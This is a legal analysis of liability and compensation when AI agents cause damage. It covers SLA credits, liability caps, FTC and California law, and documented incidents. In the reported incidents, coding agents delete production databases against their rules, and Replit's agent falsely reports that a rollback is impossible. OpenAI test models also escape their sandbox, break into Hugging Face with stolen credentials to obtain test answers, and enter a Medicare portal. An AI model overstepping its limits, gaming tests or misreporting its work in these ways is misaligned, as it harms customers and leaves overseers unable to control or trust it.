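In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement about companies that secretly steer a model away from accurate answers. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC seeks comment on AI accuracy policy statement* (2026) notes that the proposal quotes AI companies' own marketing as evidence of what they have told the public. The FTC could treat safety marketing the same way, although the proposal is not about agents.

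FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson discussed AI agents at a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026. Brinsa's *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026) reports that he objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" and argued that where companies had described a system as out of control, the audit trails later showed it following instructions. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* quotes him as saying that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?"

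This makes it harder for a vendor to blame a rogue agent, but it does not always help the customer, who may have given the instruction. It also fits some incidents poorly. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, after PocketOS had given it explicit safety rules. Brinsa notes that the agent broke its rules but never exceeded its access. The remarks are not law, and Ferguson's record suggests that he cares more about what a company claims than about what its product could do. As a commissioner in 2024, he opposed the case against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews, but supported the one against DoNotPay, which had exaggerated what its AI legal service could do.

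Five days after Ferguson spoke, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, the Associated Press reported in *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). A senior official said the agency planned to demand information and testimony from executives, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. In early October, Brinsa noted that the FTC had not specified which products it was examining or whether it was building a deception case.

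The day before the FTC confirmed the investigation, the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. The companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". A customer probably could not sue to enforce it, since the promises were not part of any sale. But Zweifel-Keegan argues that the FTC can enforce such commitments, presumably on the theory that announcing a safeguard without providing it is deceptive.

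### Who gets the money

Customers cannot sue under the FTC Act, so they depend on the agency to recover money for them. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could not obtain refunds through its power to seek injunctions, which had been the quickest route. For an ordinary deceptive claim, the FTC must now usually obtain an order in its own administrative process and then go to court under section 19 of the Act. There it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. If it succeeds, the court can award refunds and damages to injured companies as well as consumers.

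Most cases settle before that, and the sums can be small. DoNotPay paid $193,000 under an order the FTC finalized in 2025. VanDruff and Cahill (2026), in *FTC Oversight Hearing*, report Senator Ted Cruz's figure that the agency returned $3.2 billion in a single year, but that total covers every kind of case. A refund of subscription fees would also not cover the loss of a database.

State attorneys general can also sue under state consumer protection laws. According to MLex (2026), Wilf-Townsend of Georgetown thinks these laws are "most flexible" when attorneys general use them, while some limit what private individuals can do. In California, the attorney general can seek restitution for customers as well as civil penalties.

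### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also prohibits companies that train the most powerful models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage that risk. The law took effect in January 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and not mislead the public about whether they do. A statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances does not break these rules.

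The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out most damage that agents do to customers. It covers a model's contribution, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control. A false statement that an agent asks before deleting files would not normally qualify, but a false statement that the developer keeps dangerous models isolated might. The state would not have to wait for a catastrophe to act, because the statement itself is the violation. The law does not cover many agent vendors, because they have never trained a model of that size.

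The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and applies only to the largest developers. Only the California attorney general can sue for it, and SB 53 gives injured customers no share. A customer might try to sue over a violation under the state's unfair competition law. Even if a court allowed the claim, that law offers private claimants restitution but not damages, so the retailer could at best recover what it paid for the agent.

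## How much would a customer recover under standard terms?

A customer that proves the vendor broke a promise may still recover very little. In the hypothetical example below, an agent causes $4 million of damage and the customer recovers at most $120,000. The service credit adds almost nothing, so the amount recovered depends on the exclusion of consequential loss and the liability cap.

### How vendors calculate a service credit

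Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for running AI models, has a fairly typical scheme. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023), Amazon's cloud business divides the month into five-minute intervals. For each one, it works out what share of the customer's requests went through without a "500" error, the code for a fault on the server. It then averages the intervals:

Uptime = average of (requests without a server error ÷ all requests)

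Credit = the month's charges × the credit percentage

The credit percentage is 10% if uptime falls below 99.9%, 25% below 99.0% and 100% below 95.0%.

Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, last changed in June 2026, counts minutes instead:

Uptime = (minutes in the month − minutes of downtime) ÷ minutes in the month

For most models, Google credits 10% of the bill if uptime falls below 99.5%, 25% if it falls below 99.0% and 50% if it falls below 95.0%. A minute counts as downtime only if it is part of a stretch of at least five minutes in which more than 5% of valid requests failed with a server error.

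Suppose a customer with a $10,000 monthly bill suffers a complete three-hour outage. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so uptime is 43,020 ÷ 43,200, or 99.58%. AWS would owe $1,000 and Google would owe nothing. AWS would also owe nothing if the customer had sent no requests during the outage, because it treats an interval without requests as fully available.

Google and AWS give credits only to customers who claim them. A Google customer must notify technical support within 30 days of becoming eligible and provide log files that show the downtime. AWS allows until the end of the second billing cycle after the incident, but it requires the customer's request logs, the availability figure for every affected interval, and the words "SLA Credit Request" in the subject line. A customer that doesn't meet these requirements loses the credit. Both companies apply credits to future bills, so a customer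 that leaves after an outage may be unable to use them.

### What the exclusive remedy bars

The credit is normally all the customer can claim for that failure. If the three-hour outage cost an online shop $50,000 in sales, the shop would get its $1,000 from AWS and could not sue for the other $49,000, unless a court refused to enforce the clause.

The clause's wording determines whether it also blocks a claim over an agent's conduct. Google makes the credit the exclusive remedy for "any failure by Google to meet the SLO" (service level objective). If an agent destroys data while the service is meeting that target, the clause does not block the customer's other claims.

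AWS's clause is broader, covering "any unavailability, non-performance, or other failure by us to provide Amazon Bedrock". If a model on Bedrock generated a command that wiped a database, AWS could argue that this was non-performance and that the only remedy was a credit, which the customer would not qualify for. The customer would answer that the command ran because AWS did provide Bedrock. That seems the more natural reading, but a Google customer wouldn't need to make this argument.

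Microsoft's *Service Level Agreement for Microsoft Online Services* (2025) makes credits the only remedy for "any performance or availability issues". "Performance" could mean how well an agent does its work, or only how fast the service runs. Another passage pairs "performance degradation" with "latency issues", which suggests speed. Microsoft also says it will not award credits to compensate for lost revenue or operational costs.

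### An agent can meet its service level while it destroys data

Most of these documents predate agents or treat them like any other online service. An exception is the *Standard Service Level Agreement for AI Agents* from commercetools, which sells software for running online shops. The company commits to 99.0% availability for its agents. An agent counts as available if it accepts a properly formed request and returns a response in the right format without a server error. The agreement explicitly excludes "output correctness, task success, or latency" from availability.

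Suppose a shop asks an agent to delete its test orders, and the agent deletes every order and then returns a correctly formatted message that the job is done. That request counts as a success under this definition, so the vendor has not missed a service level.

The SLA also excludes changes in the behavior of third-party AI models and the accuracy of their outputs. It provides no service credits. During the initial period of general release, commercetools commits only to "commercially reasonable efforts" to meet the 99.0% target.

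Certainly's *Service Level Agreement (SLA)* (2024) sets an even lower uptime target for its AI agent service, 95%, which allows 36 hours of downtime in a 30-day month. If Certainly misses the target, the customer gets a credit of 5% of the monthly fee, but gets nothing if a supplier such as OpenAI caused the downtime.

The model developers promise no more about their agents' conduct. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* offers 99.9% uptime on a premium service for programmers and, for some older models, a minimum speed. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* adds that eligible enterprise customers may receive credits if a model is too slow. Anthropic's *Service tiers* offers only "best-effort availability" on the standard tier, and Anthropic no longer sells the tier that targeted 99.5% uptime.

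The credits are modest even for downtime. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reports that Anthropic's programming interface was available about 99.05% of the time over the 90 days to late April 2026, with roughly 20 hours of disruption. The table shows what a customer paying $10,000 a month would receive if each service had that level of availability for a month. The amounts are approximate because the vendors measure uptime differently. For example, Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, counts the messages it could not answer because of a system error.

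| Service | Credit starts below | Credit at 99.05% uptime |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 99.9% | $1,000 |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | 99.5% | $1,000 |
| Copilot Studio | 99.9% | $1,000 |
| commercetools agents | No credit (target 99.0%) | $0 |
| Certainly agents | 95% | $0 |

### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, a company has paid $10,000 a month for a coding agent for more than a year. The agent deletes the live database that the business runs on, and then the backups. Restoring the data from other records costs $300,000. The company also loses $2.7 million in profit while its systems are down and pays $1 million to settle claims from its own customers, bringing the total loss to $4 million.

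The service credit is zero because the agent was available all night. If the vendor's service had also been down for ten hours that month for unrelated reasons, uptime would have been 98.6%, and under a scheme like AWS's the company would have received 25% of its monthly fee, or $2,500. That credit would compensate for the outage, and it equals about 0.06% of the loss from the deletion.

The company's claim can go further only if the vendor broke a promise. Suppose the vendor's documentation said the agent asks before it deletes anything, and the company can prove breach of warranty. ACC Docket's *Limitation-of-Liability Clauses in Commercial Contracting* describes the kind of clause the company would then face. The clause allows only direct damages and caps them at the payments made in the preceding twelve months.

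On the usual view, the restoration cost is a direct loss, while the lost business and claims are consequential losses. Excluding consequential losses therefore leaves $300,000. The cap is 12 months of fees at $10,000 a month, so the company recovers $120,000, or 3% of its $4 million loss, before legal fees. A 12-month cap would cover the full restoration cost only if the company paid at least $25,000 a month.

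If the contract counts only fees already paid, the cap would be lower for a newer customer, at about $30,000 for a company in its fourth month. Certainly's terms limit its total liability for any claim connected with the agreement to 5% of the monthly fee for the affected period, which is $500 on a $10,000 monthly fee.

The next table shows how the amount recovered changes if an arbitrator classifies the losses differently. The last column assumes that an exception, such as one for gross negligence, removes the cap but not the exclusion of consequential loss.

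| What the arbitrator decides | Loss still recoverable | Recovery with the cap | Recovery without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contract excludes restoration as "loss of data" | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Only restoration is direct | $300,000 | $120,000 | $300,000 |
| Restoration and lost profit are direct | $3 million | $120,000 | $3 million |
| All the losses are direct | $4 million | $120,000 | $4 million |

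The restoration costs alone exceed the cap, so proving that the lost profit was direct would increase the company's recovery only if the cap were higher or an exception removed it. The company's main risk is losing the argument about data, which would reduce its recovery from $120,000 to zero.

### Why lawyers disagree about direct loss

The distinction between direct and consequential loss goes back to *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A carrier was late delivering a mill's broken shaft to the engineers who would make a new one, and the mill stood idle. The court refused to award the mill's lost profits because the carrier did not know that the delay would stop the mill. Under the modern rule, direct loss is what ordinarily follows from that kind of breach, while consequential loss depends on the customer's particular circumstances. A vendor that knew of those circumstances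 can be liable for consequential loss, but standard terms exclude it.

Lost profit can be a direct or a consequential loss, but contracts often treat it as always consequential. According to an article from the law firm Weil, many lawyers who negotiate company acquisitions believe all lost profits are consequential, so their clauses often exclude direct losses too. *Consequential Damages Redux*, a later article, quotes a complaint that lists of excluded losses may come from "lawyers who themselves were unclear on what those terms actually mean".

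Whether a customer can claim lost profits or data can depend on a single word. Anthropic's business terms use "including" before their list of excluded losses, which leaves customers room to claim those losses when they are direct. A contract that excludes "consequential damages or any lost profits or data" bars even direct losses of profits or data.

The agent losses on Clifford Chance's list fall on different sides of the line:

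- **A mispriced product.** If a shop buys an agent to set prices and the agent offers a $200 item for $20, the missing $180 on each sale is the immediate result of the agent doing its job badly. The shop has a strong argument that this is direct loss, even though an accountant would call it lost profit.
- **A regulatory fine.** This depends on which rules apply to the customer, so it looks consequential. The customer's case is better if the vendor sold the agent specifically to keep it compliant with those rules.
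- **Lost revenue from disruption, or a damaged reputation.** Here the loss depends on the customer's own trade and its relations with its customers. The vendor will usually win this argument.
- **A deleted database.** Almost any business that loses a live database has to restore it, so the cost of restoration looks direct. The sales it loses in the meantime look more like the mill's profits.

The customer's argument is therefore strongest when the agent causes the loss by failing at the task the vendor sold it for, which favors customers who buy an agent for one narrow purpose. The vendor of a general-purpose coding agent can say that it didn't know what the customer would connect the agent to.

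An article for manufacturers on Mondaq lists excess inventory, urgent freight and lost production among other losses that a waiver may bar. Lost production is harder to recover than urgent freight, which resembles restoration because the customer spends the money to correct the agent's mistake.

American case law on data is discouraging for customers. In the Eleventh Circuit's *Silverpop Systems, Inc. v. Leading Market Technologies, Inc.* (2016), a marketing company uploaded its list of email addresses to a vendor's online tool. Hackers got into the part of the vendor's network that held the list and may have taken the list. The company claimed that the list had lost its market value. According to Winston & Strawn's *Court rules vendor not liable for damages after data breach*, the court held that this was a consequential loss, which the contract excluded. The negligence claim also failed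 because the company had no evidence of the standard of care in its industry. Data Protection Report's *Recent case highlights the dangers of consequential damage waivers in IT contracts* (2016) notes that the exclusion barred all damages from the breach.

*Silverpop* is a better guide to what would happen if an agent sent a customer list to a competitor than if it deleted the list, though a vendor would certainly cite the case after a deletion too. The marketing company in *Silverpop* still had its list and was suing over what the list was worth to others, whereas a company whose database is gone has to pay to rebuild it.

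### Could a service level cover safe behavior?

SLAs measure uptime partly because it is easy to measure, but researchers have begun to ask what else an SLA for agents could measure. *AgentSLA* (Jouneaux and Cabot, 2025) proposes a list of qualities for AI agents and a computer language in which a vendor and customer can write down the levels they agree on.

They start from ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard that divides software quality into nine broad characteristics, and extend it. Among the additions are sustainability, fairness, and autonomy, meaning how much the agent involves its user. A set of metrics makes many of these qualities measurable:

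- accuracy, as the percentage of correct predictions
- robustness, for example as the smallest change in the input that changes the result
- speed, including the time before the agent produces its first token (a word or piece of a word)
- bias, as the share of bias tests that the agent passes
- energy and water use, and carbon emissions
- the level of human oversight

Each service level compares a metric with a threshold. In the worked example, the average time to the first token over the last ten messages must be under one second. Each metric can include a margin of uncertainty, because an agent may not behave the same way twice. The language can also express drift, by subtracting a metric's average in one period from its average in the next. A customer could use this to detect declining accuracy, which an ordinary uptime figure would not show.

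None of the metrics counts destructive or unauthorized actions. Accuracy comes closest, but an agent that handles 9,999 requests correctly and deletes a database on the next one is still 99.99% accurate. Users cannot yet add their own metrics, though Jouneaux and Cabot plan to allow it. They have only partly validated their list of qualities on real agent systems.

AgentSLA does not provide for credits, damages or other payments. The nearest thing to a remedy is a suggestion for future work, software that would switch to a different agent when the current one missed its agreed service levels. Switching could help if an agent was slow, but not if it had already deleted the customer's data.

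To measure safe conduct, the parties could list the systems that matter most and require a recorded human approval before the agent deletes anything in them. They would have to require approval for every deletion rather than a percentage of them. If the target were 99.9% and the agent made 5,000 deletions in a month, the vendor could miss five approvals and still comply, even if one of those five deletions removed the production database. The parties would also need records that the agent could not change. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) warns that a misbehaving agent may try to alter its own records, and notes that users who suffer harm today depend on human processes for any recourse.

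Microsoft already does something similar for email, in an SLA appendix that offers credits when its filters make the wrong decision, even though the service is running. If a known virus gets through and causes an infection, the customer can claim 25% of the monthly fee. The credit is also 25% if the filters treat more than one in 250,000 legitimate business emails as spam, and it rises to 100% at one in 100. Customers have to accept that classifying spam is subjective and that Microsoft will estimate the error rate in good faith. The virus promise avoids most of that difficulty, because a virus counts as known only if widely used commercial scanners can detect it. A single infection is also enough for a claim, however well the filters perform on average.

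An agent vendor could make the same kind of promise about unapproved deletions, but a customer should be careful about accepting it on Microsoft's terms, which make the credit the only remedy. In the invented example, the company could recover $120,000 for breach of the documentation warranty. If the vendor instead promised the same safeguard as a service level, with a 25% credit as the only remedy, the company would get $2,500.

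## Who has paid when agents did damage?

In two well-documented cases, an agent deleted a customer's database and the customer recovered the data from backups. The public accounts of those cases mention only one payment, a refund that one vendor promised. A Canadian small-claims tribunal made the only award of damages described below, ordering a business to pay for a mistake by the chatbot it used. Agents that OpenAI was testing have also broken into other organizations' systems. Two lawsuits followed, but neither plaintiff is an organization whose systems the agents entered.

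### When the customer ran the agent

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 it was using a coding agent from Cursor that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent found a token, or digital key, with blanket access to PocketOS's storage at Railway, its cloud provider. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes how the agent deleted the production database and its volume-level backups with a single command to Railway. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's interface did not require confirmation, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*.

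PocketOS had to fall back on a three-month-old backup, so reservations and customer sign-ups were missing over a busy weekend. Railway, which was neither the agent's vendor nor the model developer, later restored the lost data from off-site disaster backups. A press report in the AI Incident Database (2026) credits Railway with the "happy ending". Without Railway's off-site copies, PocketOS might have lost three months of records permanently.

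Crane blamed Cursor's agent, Railway's interface and an industry that "markets AI safety faster than it ships it". It is not clear whether any of the companies paid PocketOS, or whether the car rental companies claimed against PocketOS. A claim against the vendor might not have been worth bringing under the usual cap of twelve months' fees. If PocketOS paid $200 a month, for example, it could have recovered at most $2,400, which might cover a few hours of a commercial lawyer's time.

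The Replit case is simpler because the vendor also provided the database. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was testing Replit's coding agent in a 12-day experiment. The agent was doing development work but had access to the production database and deleted data from it. It then reported that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, was impossible. Lemkin wrote in posts reproduced by LatestLY that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, but he got the data back either way. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data.

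Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never have been possible. According to NDTV, he promised to investigate and to refund Lemkin "for the trouble", but the report doesn't give an amount. Replit also began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. These changes probably matter more to other customers than the refund.

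In December 2025, Amazon was both the vendor and the user of an agent that did damage. Its engineers let Kiro, the company's coding agent, change a system, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that this caused a 13-hour interruption to a tool customers use to calculate their cloud costs.

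Amazon disputes that AI caused the outage. In Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, it blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and says the event was extremely limited, affecting one service in one region. In an earlier article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’*, Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected". Employees said the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them. The engineers also made the change without a second person's approval, which they would normally have needed.

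Both accounts can be true, since Kiro could have chosen the deletion and the permissions could have allowed it. But Amazon had a commercial reason to emphasize the permissions, because it sells Kiro. A vendor could give the same explanation after its agent wiped a customer's database, and it would be a strong defense under terms like OpenAI's, which make customers responsible for the access they grant.

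### When a business answers to its own customers

A business that puts an AI system in front of its customers may have to pay for what the system tells them. The best-known early ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. According to another page on the site, the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied in time, but got no refund.

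Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. This was negligent misrepresentation, a tort for which a customer might also sue a vendor that makes a careless safety claim.

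The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada had offered a C$200 coupon as a goodwill gesture and apparently wanted the tribunal to deduct it from the award. The tribunal refused because there was no evidence that Moffatt had accepted the coupon. A customer who is offered a goodwill payment by a vendor should therefore check whether accepting it would reduce or end a later claim.

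People often cite *Moffatt* for more than it decided. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy, so the tribunal did not decide whether clear terms would have protected the airline. The case also concerned what a chatbot told a passenger, which is easier to compare with a published policy than an agent's choice among many possible actions is. The tribunal did not address whether Air Canada could recover the money from a supplier, which would matter much more for an award of C$6 million than for one of C$650.

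### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI (2026) reports that it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such tasks and switched off some of its usual safeguards. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models could install software through Artifactory, another company's program. They found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it as one step in reaching the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test. They got into Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and more unknown flaws, and took test solutions from its production database.

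The hacking lasted from July 9 to July 13 and involved more than 17,600 actions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. Hugging Face stopped it but could not reverse the copying of its data, and began reconstructing the events itself. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that commercial AI tools refused to analyze the attacker's code, so Hugging Face ran an open Chinese model on its own servers.

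Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward on July 21, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed there had been "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI worked with Hugging Face on the investigation and gave it access to a program that offers OpenAI's cybersecurity capabilities to defenders, but OpenAI's account mentions no payment.

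Delangue then demanded that OpenAI publish the full record of what the agents had done and commit $100 million of computing power so that Hugging Face's community could build defenses. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) presents the demands as an alternative to a lawsuit. By late July OpenAI had agreed to neither, and the companies do not appear to have announced a deal since.

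Delangue asked for the $100 million on behalf of a wider community, so it is not an estimate of Hugging Face's loss. It could also cost OpenAI much less. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, cites a report that OpenAI sells computing power at a 70% margin. If Delangue valued the $100 million at OpenAI's selling prices, providing it would cost OpenAI about $30 million. The Next Web notes that paying would set a price for a kind of accident that is likely to happen again.

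OpenAI has spent heavily on its own investigation, but that spending does not compensate any victims. By early August, it had used 3 million hours of processor time to search billions of log entries. Experts told Forlini that the processor time was worth between $4 million and $15 million, although OpenAI may have diverted the capacity from research instead of buying more.

Fortune (2026) reports that Modal Labs said an OpenAI agent had also accessed its systems. OpenAI acknowledged that the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, using one account as a relay and another to store data. It promised to notify the owners.

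### The two lawsuits

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI in a California court on September 29. LASST accuses OpenAI of knowingly causing unauthorized access to Hugging Face's computers, reports Lotz (2026) in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. LASST also argues that responding to the incident diverted its work and resources. It seeks an injunction against further break-ins under the state's unfair competition law, which does not offer damages to private claimants. OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

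California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a second suit on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. It also alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public with assurances about secure test environments and robust monitoring. A court may have to decide what an AI company's published safety claims are worth, even though no customer is suing over them.

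Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he calls risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). But the complaint's title does not list damages, so Hugging Face might get nothing even if the state wins. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent incident*).

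The two sides may disagree about when OpenAI found out. In July OpenAI wrote that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. According to the complaint, OpenAI has itself said that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. If the complaint is right, this would help anyone trying to show that OpenAI's monitoring was careless.

### The Medicare portal

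Less is public about the Australian incident. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI research model got into a restricted portal for statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI told Services Australia, the government agency responsible for the portal, on September 10, twelve weeks later. Its review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026).

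Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the Medicare breach public in late September. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports him saying that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage". He also complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure. The incident may have compromised three other government systems, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026). The government also had delays, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces through officials' emails and texts.

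White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to members of the Australian Parliament in early October and described new safety measures. It is unclear whether Australia has asked for money. If nobody's records were exposed, its main loss is probably the cost of investigating, which is much harder to turn into a large claim than a deleted database.

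### How the companies divided the blame

In each incident where the details are public, the agent could do damage only because of some other weakness.

| Incident | What the agent did | Permissions | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Deleted a live database, against its rules | The token it found gave blanket access | Railway's interface needed no confirmation |
| Replit | Deleted live data and wrongly reported that rollback was impossible | An agent doing development work could change live data | Replit did not yet separate the databases automatically |
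| Amazon | Reportedly chose to delete and recreate an environment | The engineer had broader permissions than expected | The change went through without a second approval |
| Hugging Face | Left a test environment to look for the answers | The models used stolen credentials | Software at both companies had unknown flaws |
| Medicare portal | Entered a restricted portal | Not clear | Not clear |

A company can therefore nearly always blame something other than its agent, and is often right to. At PocketOS the weaknesses involved several companies, so each could blame another. Replit controlled both the agent and the database, so it had nobody else to blame, which may help explain why its chief executive apologized so quickly.

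The cause of the damage also affects what OpenAI might owe Hugging Face. Some security researchers suspect that OpenAI configured its test environment badly. The Next Web suggests that if one engineer made a mistake, OpenAI owes an apology, not a $100 million fund. In a lawsuit, however, such a mistake could make OpenAI more likely to be held liable, because a badly configured environment is evidence of negligence. OpenAI could defend itself more easily if an unknown flaw had defeated careful precautions. Blaming the agent would help OpenAI little, at least in California, where, as Lotz notes, a law signed in 2025 prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own.

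### Why the public record is incomplete

Only one of these six incidents has produced a ruling on liability, and only one other has led to the lawsuits described above, but vendors may have paid other customers privately. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms send disputes to arbitration, which is normally private, and companies that settle usually agree to keep the terms confidential. A vendor that had paid a customer in full would have good reason not to disclose it, since other customers might ask for the same. Delta Air Lines' public suit against the security company CrowdStrike tests a software vendor's liability limits, but it may be a poor guide to cases about agents because it concerns a faulty update.

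Many incidents may also never become public. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it refused to give the state detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. An organization cannot claim compensation for a break-in it doesn't know about. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI.

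The two database cases are also unusual because both founders publicly described the damage soon after it happened. Masad began his reply by saying that Replit had seen Lemkin's post. A customer without an audience might have waited longer for help or received no refund offer, and would have had to rely on its own backups and whatever the contract allowed.

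## When do American courts refuse to enforce a disclaimer or cap?

American courts usually enforce disclaimers and liability caps between businesses, even when the cap is tiny compared with the loss. They make exceptions for some kinds of serious misconduct, and occasionally for terms that were grossly unfair from the start. Most customers whose agent caused damage would struggle to qualify for these exceptions, because the vendor seldom intended what the agent did.

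Courts enforce these terms mainly because the parties agreed on who would bear which risk and set the price accordingly. New York's highest court relied on that reasoning in *Metropolitan Life v. Noble Lowndes* (1994). A software supplier had abandoned a job for its own financial reasons. The contract excluded consequential damages except for "willful acts", and the customer argued that abandoning the job was willful. The court held that the exception required truly harmful conduct, and that a deliberate breach to save money did not qualify. A vendor that left out an expensive safeguard could cite this case to argue that an exception for willful misconduct does not apply.

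Courts also assume that a business could have negotiated, bought insurance or gone to a competitor. The assumption about competitors is less convincing for agents sold on standard terms, since most competitors cap their liability too.

### When the only remedy fails

Section 2-719 of the Uniform Commercial Code lets a seller of goods limit the buyer to one remedy, such as repair. But if circumstances cause that remedy to "fail of its essential purpose", the buyer can use the Code's ordinary remedies. This typically happens when the seller promises only to fix the product and then can't.

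In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register*, a manufacturer paid $46,020 for a computer system that was supposed to handle six business functions. More than a year later, most of them still didn't work. The contract limited the buyer to having errors corrected and excluded consequential damages. The trial court awarded about $121,000, more than half of it for consequential loss. In 1980 a federal appeals court agreed that the repair remedy had failed, but held that the exclusion of consequential damages was a separate term and still applied. The trial court then recalculated the direct loss as the difference between what the system would have been worth if it had worked as promised and what it was actually worth. The new award was about $202,000, more than four times the price, and the appeals court upheld it in 1982.

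Some courts go further. In *RRX Industries v. Lab-Con* (1985), another federal appeals court, applying California law, let a buyer recover consequential damages over laboratory software that had never worked properly. The court considered the seller's failure so fundamental that it enforced neither the exclusion of those damages nor the clause limiting the buyer to repairs.

Vendors often try to prevent that result by stating that their limits apply "even if a limited remedy fails of its essential purpose". This wording is good evidence that the parties meant the cap and the exclusion to apply independently of the limited remedy, and courts that follow *Chatlos* are likely to enforce it. It does not protect vendors from the rules on unconscionability or gross negligence, which do not depend on the parties' intent.

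Section 2-719 would help a customer whose contract offered only to have the agent try the task again, because a second attempt doesn't bring back a deleted database. It is much less useful against a cap, which rarely fails the way a promise to repair does, because the vendor can pay the capped amount. The buyer in *Chatlos* recovered so much partly because its contract didn't cap damages at one year's fees.

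The customer must also persuade the court to apply Article 2, which covers goods. A federal appeals court treated software as goods in *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), but that case concerned programs supplied on a physical medium. A hosted agent runs on the vendor's or a cloud provider's servers, and the customer gets access to it. Fortnow and Kim argue that tangibility is an outdated test for what counts as a product in product liability law, because so many ordinary products now depend on software. A customer could make a similar argument about Article 2. If the court rejected it and also declined to apply the Code by analogy, it could still consider the general law of unconscionability, which also applies to services.

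### Unconscionable terms

Under section 2-302, a court can refuse to enforce a term that was unconscionable when the parties made the contract. Under section 2-719, excluding consequential damages for personal injury from consumer goods is presumptively unconscionable, but excluding them for commercial loss is not. California has a statute similar to section 2-302 that covers all contracts.

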